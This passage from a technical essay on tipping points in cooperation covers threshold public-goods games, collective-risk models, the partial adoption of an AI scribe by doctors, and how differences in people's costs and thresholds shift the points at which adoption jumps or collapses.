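The chance of being pivotal is greatest at x = 50%, where it is 0.375. As c/b rises towards 0.375, the stable share falls and the critical share rises until they meet at 50%. Any further increase in cost sends cooperation from 50% to zero. Lowering the cost afterwards doesn't restart cooperation, because nobody can be pivotal when nobody contributes, so any positive cost deters people. Cooperation restarts only if the initial share of cooperators exceeds the critical share at the new cost, which is 28% of the population at c/b = 0.24, 10%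 at 0.05 and 4% at 0.01.

Contributions restart by themselves only when the common incentive s exceeds c, and they collapse when s falls below c − 0.375b. This window is 0.375b wide, compared with b for a club benefit with the same step. A subsidy slightly larger than the cost would bring everyone in, and adoption would settle at 72% after the subsidy ended.

Penalties and bonuses affect the critical share differently. *Evolutionary branching and consistency in human cooperation* (Glaubitz and Fu, 2023) studies a game of several rounds in which each player cooperates with some probability. A large enough penalty for people who never cooperate removes the critical share, so cooperation grows from any starting level. A bonus for people who cooperate in every round can't remove it, because someone who rarely cooperates has almost no chance of earning the bonus. But once the population is past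 the critical share, a large enough bonus takes it to full cooperation.

### Who gets the benefit, and who gets a refund

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed this situation in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, two decades before the evolutionary models. Each member of a single group decides whether to make a fixed contribution to a good that requires a certain number of contributions. Without refunds, the payoffs match those of the example. Because the set of players is also fixed, the outcome in which exactly three of five people contribute is an equilibrium, and an efficient one. Groups that form at random can't settle into that arrangement, and sometimes have too many contributors or too few.

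They also study a rule that refunds contributions if the good is not provided. They show that for every equilibrium without refunds in which people contribute with some probability, there is a corresponding equilibrium with refunds in which the expected number of contributors is higher. In the population model, a refund also removes the critical share.

*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) gives a rule for how many equilibria can lie between 0% and 100% cooperation. The rule uses a list of what a person gains by cooperating when 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1 of the others cooperate. If the sign changes once along the list, ignoring zeros, there is exactly one such equilibrium, and if it changes twice, there are two or none. Zero cooperation is stable only if the first non-zero entry is negative.

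With N = 5, M = 3, b = 1 and c = 0.24, the lists are:

| Who receives the benefit | Gain when 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 others cooperate | Critical share | Stable shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators only | −0.24, −0.24, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76 | 24% | 0% and 100% |
| Whole group | −0.24, −0.24, 0.76, −0.24, −0.24 | 28% | 0% and 72% |
| Whole group, with refunds | 0, 0, 0.76, −0.24, −0.24 | none | 74% |

With a refund, an early contributor loses nothing if the group fails and gains if it succeeds, so even a few contributors do better than those who hold back. The refund also prevents the collapse. At c = 0.5b, contributions fall to zero without a refund, while the stable share with one is 54%. These results assume a full refund that people trust the organiser to pay.

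Biologists came to the problem by studying animals that hunt in groups. Bach, Helvik and Christiansen (2006), in *The evolution of n-player cooperation*, combined a threshold with replicator dynamics. They found that cooperation is suddenly lost at a critical cost, and that there is an unstable share of cooperators below which cooperation cannot get started. Their payoffs are more general than the single step used here. As Peña and colleagues describe them, each contributor bears a constant cost, and all players receive a benefit that can vary with the number of contributors. Two interior equilibria exist below a critical cost and none above it.

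Bach and colleagues stress that a three-player game already behaves differently from any two-player game. With two players and a single step, a player's chance of being pivotal is x if both must contribute and 1 − x if one is enough. Either line crosses the cost only once, so a critical share and a stable mixture can't occur together. With three players and two contributors needed, the chance is 2x(1−x), which rises and then falls, so both can occur. In that game, cooperation collapses from 50% when c exceeds 0.5b.

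### How many contributors the group needs

The required number M changes both the critical share and the cost that cooperation can survive. For groups of five with c/b = 0.24:

| Contributors needed (M) | Critical share | Stable share | Highest c/b that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 30% | 1 |
| 2 | 8% | 51% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 28% | 72% | 0.375 |
| 4 | 49% | 92% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 70% | 100% | 1 |

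Requiring more contributors makes cooperation harder to start but more widespread once it has started. If one contributor is enough, people contribute even when nobody else does, so there is no critical share of cooperators and no jump. If everyone is needed, no contribution is redundant, so the high regime is full cooperation.

The last column is lowest at intermediate thresholds. If a group of five needs three contributors, the number of other contributors varies so much from group to group that a person is pivotal at most 37.5% of the time. De Jaegher (2020) finds in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* that when costs are high, both low and high thresholds lead to more cooperation than intermediate ones. At c/b = 0.4, for example, groups of five can sustain cooperation if they need two or four contributors but not if they need three.

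M can differ between people in the same population. *Cooperation and Coordination in Heterogeneous Populations with Interaction Diversity* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models pairs of people who are either strong enough to supply the good alone or so weak that they need a partner's help. M is 1 for two strong people and 2 for two weak people. If strong people meet only weak ones, the strong contribute and the weak free-ride. Both kinds can cooperate when people sometimes meet their own kind and sometimes the other, because a weak person's contribution makes a difference only when the partner is also weak.

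A contributor is less likely to be pivotal in a larger group. If a majority must contribute, the highest sustainable c/b is 0.375 in a group of 5, about 0.08 in a group of 101 and 0.025 in a group of 1,001. Palfrey and Rosenthal likewise found that, in a single group, equilibria in which people contribute with some probability "disappear" as the number of players grows. If the required number stays at three while the group grows, the highest sustainable c/b falls only to about 0.27, but the share of contributors at which cooperation collapses falls to about 2% in a group of 101.

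These figures assume that groups form at random from the whole population. Mikkelsen and Bach (2016), in *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs*, simulated 300 individuals with the same payoffs as in the example, mostly on networks where each person played only in groups of neighbours. Most networks reduced cooperation. Cooperation still collapsed abruptly, but at a lower cost of contributing, especially when people had only local connections and behaved as if they belonged to a much smaller population. Cooperation also collapsed earlier than the formula predicts when a large group needed only two contributors, because the number of contributors varied by chance and often fell short.

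### When extra contributors still help

Lionesses in Etosha National Park in Namibia hunt with two animals on the wings, which drive the prey towards one or two others waiting in the centre. This takes at least three lionesses, and four do it better. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) uses the hunt to motivate a model in which the benefit starts at a threshold number of cooperators and grows as more cooperate. The *stag hunt* is a two-person game in which cooperating is best if the other person cooperates too, and the model extends it to N people.

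Each cooperator contributes c. If k people in a group of N cooperate and k is at least M, everyone in the group receives kFc/N, where F is the factor by which the group multiplies its contributions. If k is below M, nobody receives anything. With a single step, by contrast, the benefit stays at b however many people contribute beyond the threshold.

In the stag hunt, a pivotal contributor brings in M shares of Fc/N at once, and each later contributor brings in one more. The outcome therefore depends on whether F exceeds N. Take N = 5 and M = 3 again:

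- With F = 6, each contribution beyond the third returns 1.2c to the person who makes it. Contributing pays whenever the others reach the threshold, so the critical share is 29%, and above it everyone cooperates.
- With F = 4, a pivotal contributor gets back 2.4c, but a later one only 0.8c. The critical share is 41% and the stable share 82%.
- With F below about 3.3, cooperation dies out from any starting point.

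When F is between 3.3 and 5, the stag hunt behaves like the single step, except that cooperation collapses from 60% (M/N) instead of 50%.

Pacheco and colleagues also show that these results need a population much larger than the group. With N = 10, M = 5 and F = 12, a large population moves to full cooperation once the share of cooperators passes a single critical value. If the population is only those 10 people, cooperators always lose ground. Everyone receives the same benefit but only cooperators contribute, so people who copy the highest earners stop cooperating, even when they are pivotal and would earn more by continuing. People who instead compared their own payoffs under both choices would not behave this way.

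### Contributing to avoid a loss

In the *collective-risk* model, people contribute to prevent a disaster. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) models a group of N people who each start with an endowment. Cooperators contribute a fraction c of theirs. If fewer than M members contribute, there is a probability r that everyone in the group loses what they have left. The paper's main example is international climate agreements, and experimenters have had people play a similar game.

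The expected gain from contributing, as a fraction of the endowment, is

r·C(N−1, M−1)·x^(M−1)·(1−x)^(N−M) − c.

This is the earlier formula with the risk r in place of b, so the outcome depends on the ratio c/r. Santos and Pacheco prove that the chance of being pivotal peaks at x = (M−1)/(N−1), and that two interior equilibria exist only if c/r is below the peak value. In their main example, N = 6, M = 3 and c = 0.1. The peak is 0.346 at x = 40%, so contributions can survive only if the risk is above 29%. The critical share is 20% and the stable share 63% at a risk of 50%, compared with 12% and 74% at a risk of 100%. If people come to believe the risk has fallen from 30% to 28%, contributions collapse from near 40% to zero.

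In a population of 50 whose members sometimes make mistakes or change strategy at random, the critical share is less of an obstacle because chance can carry the population across it. Santos and Pacheco find that when the risk is high, most people in such a population cooperate most of the time, whatever the starting point.

They also find that cooperation is easier to sustain in small groups. If half the members must contribute, the highest sustainable c/r falls from 0.44 in groups of 4 to about 0.12 in groups of 48. They conclude that regional climate agreements may work better than world summits. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a group that reaches its own threshold is safe whatever the other groups do, which fits the climate badly. If the danger depends on total emissions, a successful region is still exposed to the failure of the others, and its contribution is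 less likely to be pivotal than the model implies.

Networks had a better effect here than in Mikkelsen and Bach's simulations. When a few people belonged to many groups and most belonged to few, the stable share rose and the critical share fell slightly, provided the risk was high. Well-connected people play in large groups, where a fixed threshold of three is easy to meet, so they earn more when they cooperate. Members of smaller groups then copy them. Most of Mikkelsen and Bach's networks gave everyone the same number of neighbours, so this could not happen in them.

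Later models drop the assumptions that risk is fixed and that there is no enforcement. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* lets the risk change as behaviour does. In *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance*, group members vote on whether to set up a local institution that rewards or punishes. This raises cooperation most when the risk is low, which is when voluntary contributions fail.

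### Partial adoption as a trap

So far each person has had two choices, but many technologies also let people use the tool without changing anything else. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors who can adopt a health technology genuinely, adopt it partially or reject it. The main example is an AI scribe that writes up consultations. A partial adopter saves time on notes. A genuine adopter also changes appointment patterns, but this creates extra capacity only when enough colleagues do the same and the booking system changes with them.

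The collective benefit depends on *effective adoption*, e = x_G + γ·x_P, where x_G and x_P are the shares of genuine and partial adopters, and γ, which is below 1, is how much a partial adopter contributes relative to a genuine one. The benefit follows a smooth step of size B that is half complete at e = e*. Each genuine adopter receives a fraction α of it. Partial adopters receive none, so it is a club benefit. Rejecters get a payoff of zero, and partial adopters get b_P − c_P, their private benefit minus their cost. Genuine adopters get b_G − c_0 plus their part of the collective benefit, where b_G is smaller than b_P and c_0 is larger than c_P.

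As partial use is worth more than nothing, rejecters become partial adopters, and the contest is between partial and genuine adoption. Genuine adoption wins if a doctor's part of the collective benefit exceeds

(c_0 − c_P) + (b_P − b_G),

the extra cost of changing one's work plus the private benefit lost by doing so. This sum takes the place of θ, and αB takes the place of b. If αB exceeds the sum and γ is well below e*, universal partial adoption and universal genuine adoption are both stable.

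Ercole gives no numbers, but the trap can be illustrated with αB = 1, c_0 = 0.6, c_P = 0.1, b_G = 0.2, b_P = 0.3, γ = 0.2, e* = 0.5 and a logistic step of steepness 20. The hurdle is then 0.6. Every doctor gets 0.2 if all adopt partially and 0.6 if all adopt genuinely, but in either case no doctor gains by switching alone. The critical share of genuine adopters is 40%. If partial use were impossible, the hurdle would fall to 0.4, but the critical share would rise to 48%, because rejecters, unlike partial adopters, contribute nothing to effective adoption.

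Partial adopters thus raise the hurdle and also help to clear it. In the model's equation, the required level of effective adoption doesn't depend on γ, so a larger γ always lowers the critical share, which in the example is 52% at γ = 0, 40% at 0.2 and 20% at 0.4. When γ is large enough, partial adopters trigger the benefit by themselves and the trap disappears. Ercole states instead that the two effects of partial adopters can move the critical share in either direction as γ rises.

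Ercole adds a *cost ratchet*. While effective adoption is above e*, the cost of genuine adoption falls because the clinic reorganises around the new way of working, and it doesn't rise again if adoption later drops. A failed attempt can therefore make the next one easier if it kept effective adoption above e* for a while. With a steep threshold, this helps only a little. Halving c_0 in the example lowers the critical share only from 40% to 32%, because there is still almost no collective benefit below e*.

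Trust affects the outcome through α. Ercole's organisation promises doctors a share of the gains and later decides how much to hand over, and its temptation to keep more grows with the gains. If doctors expect αB to be 0.7 instead of 1, the critical share rises to 49%. If they expect less than 0.6, genuine adoption collapses even if every doctor starts with it.

Counting users doesn't reveal the trap, because in the example every doctor uses the tool in both regimes, while effective adoption is 20% in one and 100% in the other. Ercole has not fitted the model to data, so whether real clinics have two stable regimes is an open question. Use would also be widespread but shallow if the collective benefit were too small to outweigh the disruption.

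## Theory: how differences between people move the tipping point

In Ercole's clinic every doctor faces the same costs, but in most groups costs differ. These differences can remove the jump in adoption or change the incentive at which it happens. As the spread of costs widens, it can set off a jump long before it is wide enough to make jumps impossible.

### A jump caused by variety alone

Granovetter gives an example in which only the spread of thresholds changes. The personal thresholds of 100 people follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25, so a typical person joins a riot once 25 others have. People with a threshold of zero or less start the riot. With a standard deviation of 10, about one person riots. The number rises slowly to about six as the standard deviation approaches 12.2, then jumps to nearly 100. Beyond that it falls slowly towards 50, because with a very large spread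 about half the people would riot even if nobody else did, and the rest never would.

Granovetter saw "no obvious sociological way" to explain the leap, but the equilibrium relation derived earlier gives one. A person's threshold is (θ − s)/b, so a mean threshold of 25% is the same as s − μ = −0.25 when b = 1. The low regime disappears when both of these hold:

σz − Φ(z) = −0.25 and φ(z) = σ.

The solution is z = −1.54 and σ = 0.122, where Φ(z) is 6.2%. These are Granovetter's critical standard deviation and the six rioters.

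Once six people are rioting, the riot grows only if the person at the sixth percentile joins. That person's threshold is 1.54 standard deviations below the average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12.2, the threshold is 25 − 18.8 = 6.2, which is just low enough. With a standard deviation of 10, it is 9.6, and the riot stalls. A wider spread therefore helps the riot grow by lowering the thresholds of the most willing people, even though the average threshold stays the same.

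The effect reverses when the average person is reluctant. Suppose the mean threshold is 75, all 100 people are rioting, and people can leave. As the standard deviation approaches 12.2, the riot shrinks to about 94 people, then collapses to almost nobody. The wider spread makes the least willing people leave, and the others follow.

### Where the jump happens

The next table varies σ for a benefit that grows evenly with adoption, with μ = 1 and b = 1.

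| Spread of costs σ | Adoption jumps at | Size of the jump | Adoption collapses at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s = 1.00 | 0% to 100% | s = 0.00 |
| 0.10 | s = 0.79 | 5% to 100% | s = 0.21 |
| 0.20 | s = 0.65 | 12% to 100% | s = 0.35 |
| 0.25 | s = 0.59 | 17% to 99% | s = 0.41 |
| 0.30 | s = 0.55 | 23% to 95% | s = 0.45 |
| 0.35 | s = 0.52 | 30% to 86% | s = 0.48 |
| 0.40 or more | no jump | | no collapse |

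As people differ more, high adoption becomes easier to reach and also easier to lose, until the two tipping incentives meet at 0.5. A planner who treated everyone as average would expect no jump in adoption until the subsidy reached 1. With σ = 0.25, adoption would jump at just over half that subsidy. Granovetter's crowd corresponds to s = 0.75 in this table, and it tips when variety has lowered the upward tipping incentive to 0.75.

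At a tipping point, a small change in z leaves σz − Φ(z) unchanged, so a small increase in σ changes the tipping incentive by z times that increase. As σ rises, the upward tipping incentive therefore falls at a rate equal to the number of standard deviations by which the tipping person's cost is below the average. This rate is 1.66 when σ is 0.1 and 0.97 when σ is 0.25.

The same rule gives a different answer when the benefit starts at a payoff threshold x*, because the person at the fraction x* of the population always starts the jump. With normally distributed costs, the upward tipping incentive F⁻¹(x*) found earlier is

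s = μ + σΦ⁻¹(x*).

More variety makes tipping easier when x* is below one half, because Φ⁻¹(x*) is then negative, and harder when x* is above one half, because Φ⁻¹(x*) is then positive. The next table shows this for μ = 1 and b = 0.5.

| Spread of costs σ | Jump if x* = 30% | Jump if x* = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | s = 0.95, from 30% to 100% | s = 1.05, from 70% to 100% |
| 0.25 | s = 0.87, from 30% to 93% | s = 1.13, from 70% to 99% |
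| 0.50 | s = 0.74, from 30% to 68% | s = 1.26, from 70% to 94% |
| 1.00 | s = 0.48, from 30% to 49% | s = 1.52, from 70% to 85% |

The collapse always comes at an incentive 0.5 below the jump, so the two shift together. With x* at 30%, variety makes the high regime easier to reach and harder to lose. With x* at 70%, variety makes it harder to reach and easier to lose. In both columns, variety makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it.

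A benefit that starts gradually lies between the two cases. If b = 0.5 and the benefit follows a logistic curve of steepness 20 centred on 50% adoption, the jump persists until σ reaches about 1.0. If a benefit of the same size grows linearly with adoption, the jump disappears at σ = 0.2.

### Does enough variety always remove the jump?

Economists have disputed how differences between people affect tipping. Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann (1999), in *Ruling Out Multiplicity and Indeterminacy*, model an economy in which people choose between farming and manufacturing. Everyone is equally productive on a farm. In manufacturing, a person's output is their own productivity multiplied by a factor that grows with the share of people who work there, so working in manufacturing corresponds to cooperating. People die at a constant rate, and each newborn chooses a sector for life by comparing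 expected incomes.

The paper takes one stationary state, a division of workers that would persist, and widens the distribution of productivity around the person who is indifferent there. If people are similar enough, the economy has several stationary states, the chosen one is unstable, and people's beliefs about the future can determine which path the economy takes. With a moderate spread, several stationary states remain, but a slight change of beliefs near the chosen one can no longer put the economy on a different path. With a large enough spread, the chosen state is the only one, and the economy reaches it from any starting point. Herrendorf and colleagues explain that in a varied population, too few people are close to indifferent for a change of beliefs to change the choices of enough of them.

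The example with μ = 1 and b = 1 behaves the same way. At s = 0.5, 50% adoption is an equilibrium for every σ. It is the unstable critical share when σ is below 0.399 and the only equilibrium when σ is above 0.399.

The result holds only if some people would choose manufacturing even if nobody else did, and others would choose farming even if everyone else left it. In the notation used here, some costs must lie below s and others above s + b. Herrendorf and colleagues also describe an economy without such people, in which everyone farms if all the others farm and everyone manufactures if all the others do. Productivity in their model has fixed limits, and stretching its distribution never moves people past them, so universal farming and universal manufacturing remain stationary states however far it is stretched.

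Ciccone and Costain (2004), in *On payoff heterogeneity in games with strategic complementarities*, reply that variety reliably weakens feedback only when people's choices are limited, and that the strongest results concern choices between two options. They split the feedback slope into the two factors that determined it for a gradual benefit, the density of people on the margin and the slope of the benefit:

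feedback slope = f(s + b·g(x)) × b·g′(x).

In the examples where the benefit grows evenly and b = 1, the second factor, the complementarity, is 1 everywhere, so the feedback slope equals the density.

Variety among people affects the feedback slope only through the density. The average feedback slope over all adoption shares from 0% to 100% equals F(s + b) − F(s), the share of people whose choice depends on what others do. If that share stays fixed, a change in the distribution that weakens feedback at some adoption shares must strengthen it at others.

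In the same example at s = 0.5, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the feedback slope at 50% adoption from 1.6 to 0.8 but raises the slope at 0% adoption from 0.22 to 0.48. The responsive share falls from 95% to 68%, so feedback is weaker on average. With more variety, adoption no longer jumps, but it reacts more strongly to a small subsidy because feedback is stronger at the equilibrium. An extra 0.01 of subsidy adds about 4 percentage points to adoption in the more varied group, compared with 0.4 of a point for the less varied group in its low regime.

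The conclusion changes further when people choose how much to do. In another of Ciccone and Costain's examples, people divide their time between the two sectors. For one version of the technology, the time a person gives to manufacturing is proportional to the square of their productivity. If everyone starts with a productivity of 1, and then half the people drop to 0.5 while the other half rise to 1.5, average productivity is still 1. But the average of the squares rises to 1.25, so the feedback slope is 25% higher at every level of expected activity. In the case they draw, a spread of this kind creates several equilibria where there was one.

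They accept that enough variety among people removes feedback when choices have limits, because almost everyone ends up at a limit whatever others do. They doubt that people in real groups differ that much. In a speculative attack on a currency, for example, variety would guarantee a single outcome only if many holders kept their money in the currency even when they knew that many others were selling.

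Both papers thus support the limit of σ = 0.399b for a yes-or-no choice with an evenly growing benefit and normally distributed costs. Reaching this limit requires many people who make the same choice whatever others do. In the example with s = 0.5, they make up about 21% of the group when σ = 0.399, half of them always cooperating and half never. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) builds its model on this division, sorting people into those who certainly act, those who act if others do and those who never act. Herrendorf and colleagues assume a smooth benefit, so their theorem does not cover an exact payoff threshold, and the limit does not apply there.

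People can differ in more than their costs. In *Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games*, Morris and Shin bring together arguments that differences in what people know, or in whom they interact with, can leave a group with a single equilibrium.

### Camps and stubborn minorities

The standard deviation is a poor measure of how much people differ when they fall into distinct groups. Ciccone and Costain give the example of a population spread evenly between 0 and 1. Moving half of it to 0 and half to 1 raises the standard deviation but makes each person identical to half of the population.

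Suppose half of a population has a cost of 0.6 and the other half a cost of 1.6, with b = 1. The mean cost is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If costs were normally distributed with that mean and standard deviation, adoption would never jump. Here it jumps in two stages, as in the earlier example with costs of 0.7 and 1.3. Adoption jumps to 50% at s = 0.6 and stays there until s = 1.1, when it jumps to 100%.

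The low-cost camp supplies half of the benefit, which lowers the incentive that the high-cost camp needs from 1.6 to 1.1. If the low-cost camp were 80% of the population, the high-cost camp would join at 0.8. If the camps were equal in size and their costs were less than 0.5 apart, adoption by the low-cost camp would immediately lead the high-cost camp to join too. With costs of 1.0 and 1.4, for example, everyone joins at s = 1.0.

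Adoption can stop at 50% even when the high-cost camp would gain by joining together. At s = 0.8, each of its members would lose 0.3 by joining alone but gain 0.2 if the whole camp joined. People within each camp also differ, and a camp can jump only if the standard deviation within it is below about 0.2. This is half the usual limit because each camp is half of the population.

The ends of the distribution of thresholds can matter as much as its centre. Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, studies crowds in which one instigator acts first and the share of people with a threshold of x or less is x^a. A larger a means fewer people with low thresholds. In an unlimited population, everyone eventually joins if a is 0.99, but almost nobody does if a is 1.01, even though the average threshold rises only from 49.7% to 50.2%.

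If a dense cluster of people have thresholds near 100%, participation starts to grow smoothly instead of making this jump. In Fontanari's example of such a population, participation is zero when the corresponding exponent is 1, about 0.15% at 0.9 and 5% at 0.8. The cluster keeps participation below 100% at every exponent, and participation grows so slowly at first that an observer could easily miss the start.

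### Why the same campaign can work or backfire

Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021), in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, derive people's thresholds from their attitudes to unfairness. In their model, two people each decide whether to bear a cost for the environment, such as taking a slow train instead of a flight. For illustration, suppose contributing costs 1 and returns 0.8 to each of them. Contributing then lowers a person's own payoff by 0.2 whatever the other does, so someone who cares only about their own payoff never contributes.

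The model adds two motives. People dislike being worse off than the other person, with strength α, and dislike being better off, with strength β. A person with both motives contributes if the probability that the other one does is above

q* = (0.2 + α)/(α + β).

If α and β are both 0.5, this threshold is 70%. Raising β to 0.7 lowers it to 58%. A person whose β is below 0.2 never contributes. If each contribution returned only 0.6, the threshold for α = β = 0.5 would be 90%. Thresholds are higher when the behaviour is more costly or people are more self-interested.

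Berger and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical populations and do not measure anyone's thresholds. Where most people have low thresholds, as might be true of switching off the lights in a public bathroom, the critical share is 10%. Where thresholds are symmetric around the middle, as might be true of taking bottles to a recycling point, it is 50%. Where most thresholds are high, as with giving up flights, it is 90%, so a campaign that reached that share would gain only the last 10% through imitation. If enough people would never change, there is no critical share.

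A campaign can also succeed by winning over less than the critical share if its converts stay committed whatever others do. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026) analyzes the effect of such a committed group. For a symmetric, hump-shaped distribution of thresholds with a critical share of 50%, a committed group of 5% brings total adoption to 6%, and one of 10% brings it to 17%. At 11.1%, adoption reaches 25%, and with any larger committed group it reaches 100%. The committed people bring in those with low thresholds, who bring in others. If converts instead go back to responding to others, the campaign must reach 50%.

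The shape of the threshold distribution also matters. If thresholds become steadily more common as they get higher, so that F(x) = x², total adoption is 11% when 10% are committed and 67% when 40% are. It rises without a jump and reaches 100% when half the population is committed.

The same subsidy also persuades more people to cooperate in some populations than in others. Suppose that 10% cooperate and that a subsidy lowers the thresholds of a random sample by 20 percentage points. Everyone in the sample with a threshold between 10% and 30% then switches to cooperating. These people make up 32% of the sample if thresholds become steadily rarer from 0% to 100%, and 8% if thresholds become steadily more common. Berger and colleagues point out that a population with high thresholds has two disadvantages that add up, because it needs more early cooperators and gets fewer of them from the same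 subsidy. They also consider whether to target willing or reluctant people. Mittal, González-Novo López and colleagues (2025) study this choice by simulation in *Targeted incentives for social tipping in heterogeneous networked populations*.

Backfiring is easiest to see in campaigns that tell people how many others cooperate. Before such a campaign, people act on their own guesses. Some cooperate because they overestimate how many others do, and some hold back because they underestimate it. Accurate information makes the first group stop and the second group start:

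new share = old share − disappointed cooperators + pleasantly surprised newcomers.

The people who cooperate after the announcement are exactly those whose thresholds are at or below the true share. The new share is therefore F(old share), which puts the population on its best-response curve. Repeated announcements raise cooperation when the true share is above the critical share and reduce it when the share is below. If 40% of people cooperate at first, repeated announcements lead to full cooperation in the population with a critical share of 10%, and to none in the other two.

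Berger and colleagues expect accurate information to have little effect in a symmetric population where the people with low thresholds are also the optimists, because most people already behave as the information would lead them to. This means that F(old share) is close to the old share. If about half of the population cooperates, it is near its critical share, and repeated announcements could still push cooperation up or down.

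The paper cites a field study by Berger in which cafeteria customers were told what share of coffee was sold in reusable mugs. Compared with the same control group, mug use rose in a cafeteria where it was already fairly high and fell in one where it was low. The model predicts this pattern, although two cafeterias can differ in many other ways. The paper also cites evidence that people tend to underestimate how much others do for the environment compared with themselves, which makes pleasant surprises more likely.

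Groups opposed to a behaviour limit how far any of these campaigns can spread it. Berger and colleagues suggest that climate-friendly behaviour could tip among Democrats in the United States and stop there, because many Republicans see it as contrary to their identity. In the two-camp example, the first camp's participation eventually helps to bring in the second, but it would have no effect if the second camp's thresholds were 100%. Berger and colleagues therefore argue that the link between the behaviour and political identity has to be broken first.

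### Chance in who turns up

The calculations above assume a population so large that its mix of people exactly matches the assumed distribution. In smaller groups the mix varies by chance, which is why just over half of Granovetter's random crowds of 100 end with at most one rioter.

Fontanari (2026), in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, gives a formula from which the chance of the opposite outcome follows. Everyone in a crowd of n joins only if the most willing person needs nobody else, the next needs at most one other, the next at most two, and so on to the end. With evenly spread thresholds, the chance of an unbroken sequence is

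(n + 1)^(n−1)/nⁿ,

which is 2.7% for a crowd of 100. Mathematicians know this expression from a puzzle about n cars on a one-way street, each with a preferred parking space, where it gives the chance that all of them find a place.

In a crowd of N people with one instigator who is certain to act, the average share that joins is about √(π/(2N)). That is about 12 people out of 100, or 125 out of 10,000. Larger crowds have larger riots on average, but a smaller share of the people present take part.

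Chance also matters when thresholds are normally distributed. With a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 15, well above Granovetter's critical value, the best-response curve stays above the 45-degree line until nearly everyone has joined, but the gap narrows to only four people in a crowd of 100. The number of people willing to join at that point varies between random crowds with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so some crowds will stall there. Ishikawa and Fontanari find that the range of committed shares over which the outcome depends on chance narrows in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the population size, so a population a hundred times larger has a range a tenth as wide.

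Granovetter used the same idea to reinterpret data on riots in American cities between 1961 and 1968. The sociologist Seymour Spilerman had found that the size of a city's Black population predicted the number and severity of its riots far better than other city characteristics. Granovetter pointed out that crowds gather more often in larger populations. For example, if each crowd had a 10% chance of starting a large riot, a city with one crowd would have a 90% chance of avoiding one, while a city with ten crowds would have a 35% chance, even if their residents had the same thresholds. Testing this idea would require counting the crowds that dispersed as well as the riots.

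## Theory: which level of adoption a population reaches

Suppose everyone has the same personal cost, θ = 1, and the benefit grows evenly with adoption, with b = 1. Universal cooperation and no cooperation are then both equilibria at any incentive s between 0 and 1. The payoffs alone don't determine which one occurs.

Economists have explained which level of adoption a population reaches by its history, by people's beliefs about one another, or by rare mistakes. If history determines the level, adoption continues from where it is, so it jumps up at one size of incentive and down at another. If beliefs or rare mistakes determine it, adoption can switch at the same size of incentive in both directions.

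### Starting from current adoption

The earlier sections assumed that people respond to the adoption share they last saw, so a population's history determines which level of adoption it reaches. This gives the widest possible hysteresis, because each regime lasts until the incentive reaches its tipping point.

Some people prefer the common choice, and others prefer the rare one. When a new vaccine arrives, for example, some people want it only while few others have had it, because they feel unprotected, and others wait until it is common. *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2023) models populations that mix the two types. Coordinators are those who prefer the common choice, and anticoordinators are those who prefer the rare one. One randomly chosen person at a time reconsiders their choice.

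In a small group that contains both kinds, adoption can fluctuate for ever. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi prove that these fluctuations almost surely vanish as the population grows, and that the limiting dynamics always settle at an equilibrium. Its stability depends on who is indifferent there:

- If nobody is, a small change in adoption moves nobody, and the equilibrium is stable.
- If some anticoordinators are indifferent, it is also stable, because an extra cooperator makes one of them stop.
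- If some coordinators are indifferent, it is unstable, because an extra cooperator brings in more. The critical share is an equilibrium of this kind.

In one simulation by Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 40% of people are anticoordinators, who cooperate only while adoption is at most 88.5%. The rest are coordinators with thresholds between 21% and 89%. For a large population, the only equilibrium is 88.5% adoption, where most but not all of the anticoordinators cooperate. As the simulated population grew from 30 to 3,840 people, the highest and lowest long-run levels of adoption moved closer together and eventually merged.

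The starting share of cooperators does not always predict the outcome, because it can matter who the first cooperators are. In the simplest version of best response, everyone who wants to change does so at the same rate. Zusai (2017), in *Nonaggregable evolutionary dynamics under payoff heterogeneity*, considers people who switch faster when they have more to gain.

For example, let b = 1 and s = 0.5, and let half of a population have a cost of 0.9 and the other half a cost of 1.3. The low-cost half cooperates once adoption reaches 40%, and the high-cost half once it reaches 80%, so adoption is stable at 0%, 50% and 100%. Suppose a campaign has recruited all the high-cost people and none of the low-cost people. If everyone switches at the same rate, low-cost people join as fast as high-cost people leave, and adoption stays at 50%. If people switch at a rate proportional to their gain, the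 high-cost people, who gain 0.3 by leaving, leave three times as fast as the low-cost people, who gain 0.1 by joining. Adoption then falls below 40% before many low-cost people have joined, and cooperation dies out.

Zusai proves that, in games of this type, the same equilibria are stable however people switch strategies, but the way they switch affects which starting points lead to each equilibrium. Total adoption would therefore not always be enough to tell whether a campaign had moved a group past the tipping point.

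### Small differences in information

So far everyone has known the common incentive s exactly. In a *global game*, each person sees s with a small private error. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced these games with an example of two investors. They showed that even a tiny error leaves only one equilibrium, and *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) extends this result to large populations whose members all have the same payoffs.

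Suppose again that θ = 1 and b = 1, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. Anyone who estimates s to be below 0 stays out even if everyone else cooperates. Someone with an estimate of 0.05 would cooperate if sure that everyone else would, but must expect about 24% of the others to have estimates below 0 and stay out. The gain from cooperating is then at most 0.05 + 0.76 − 1 = −0.19, so this person stays out too.

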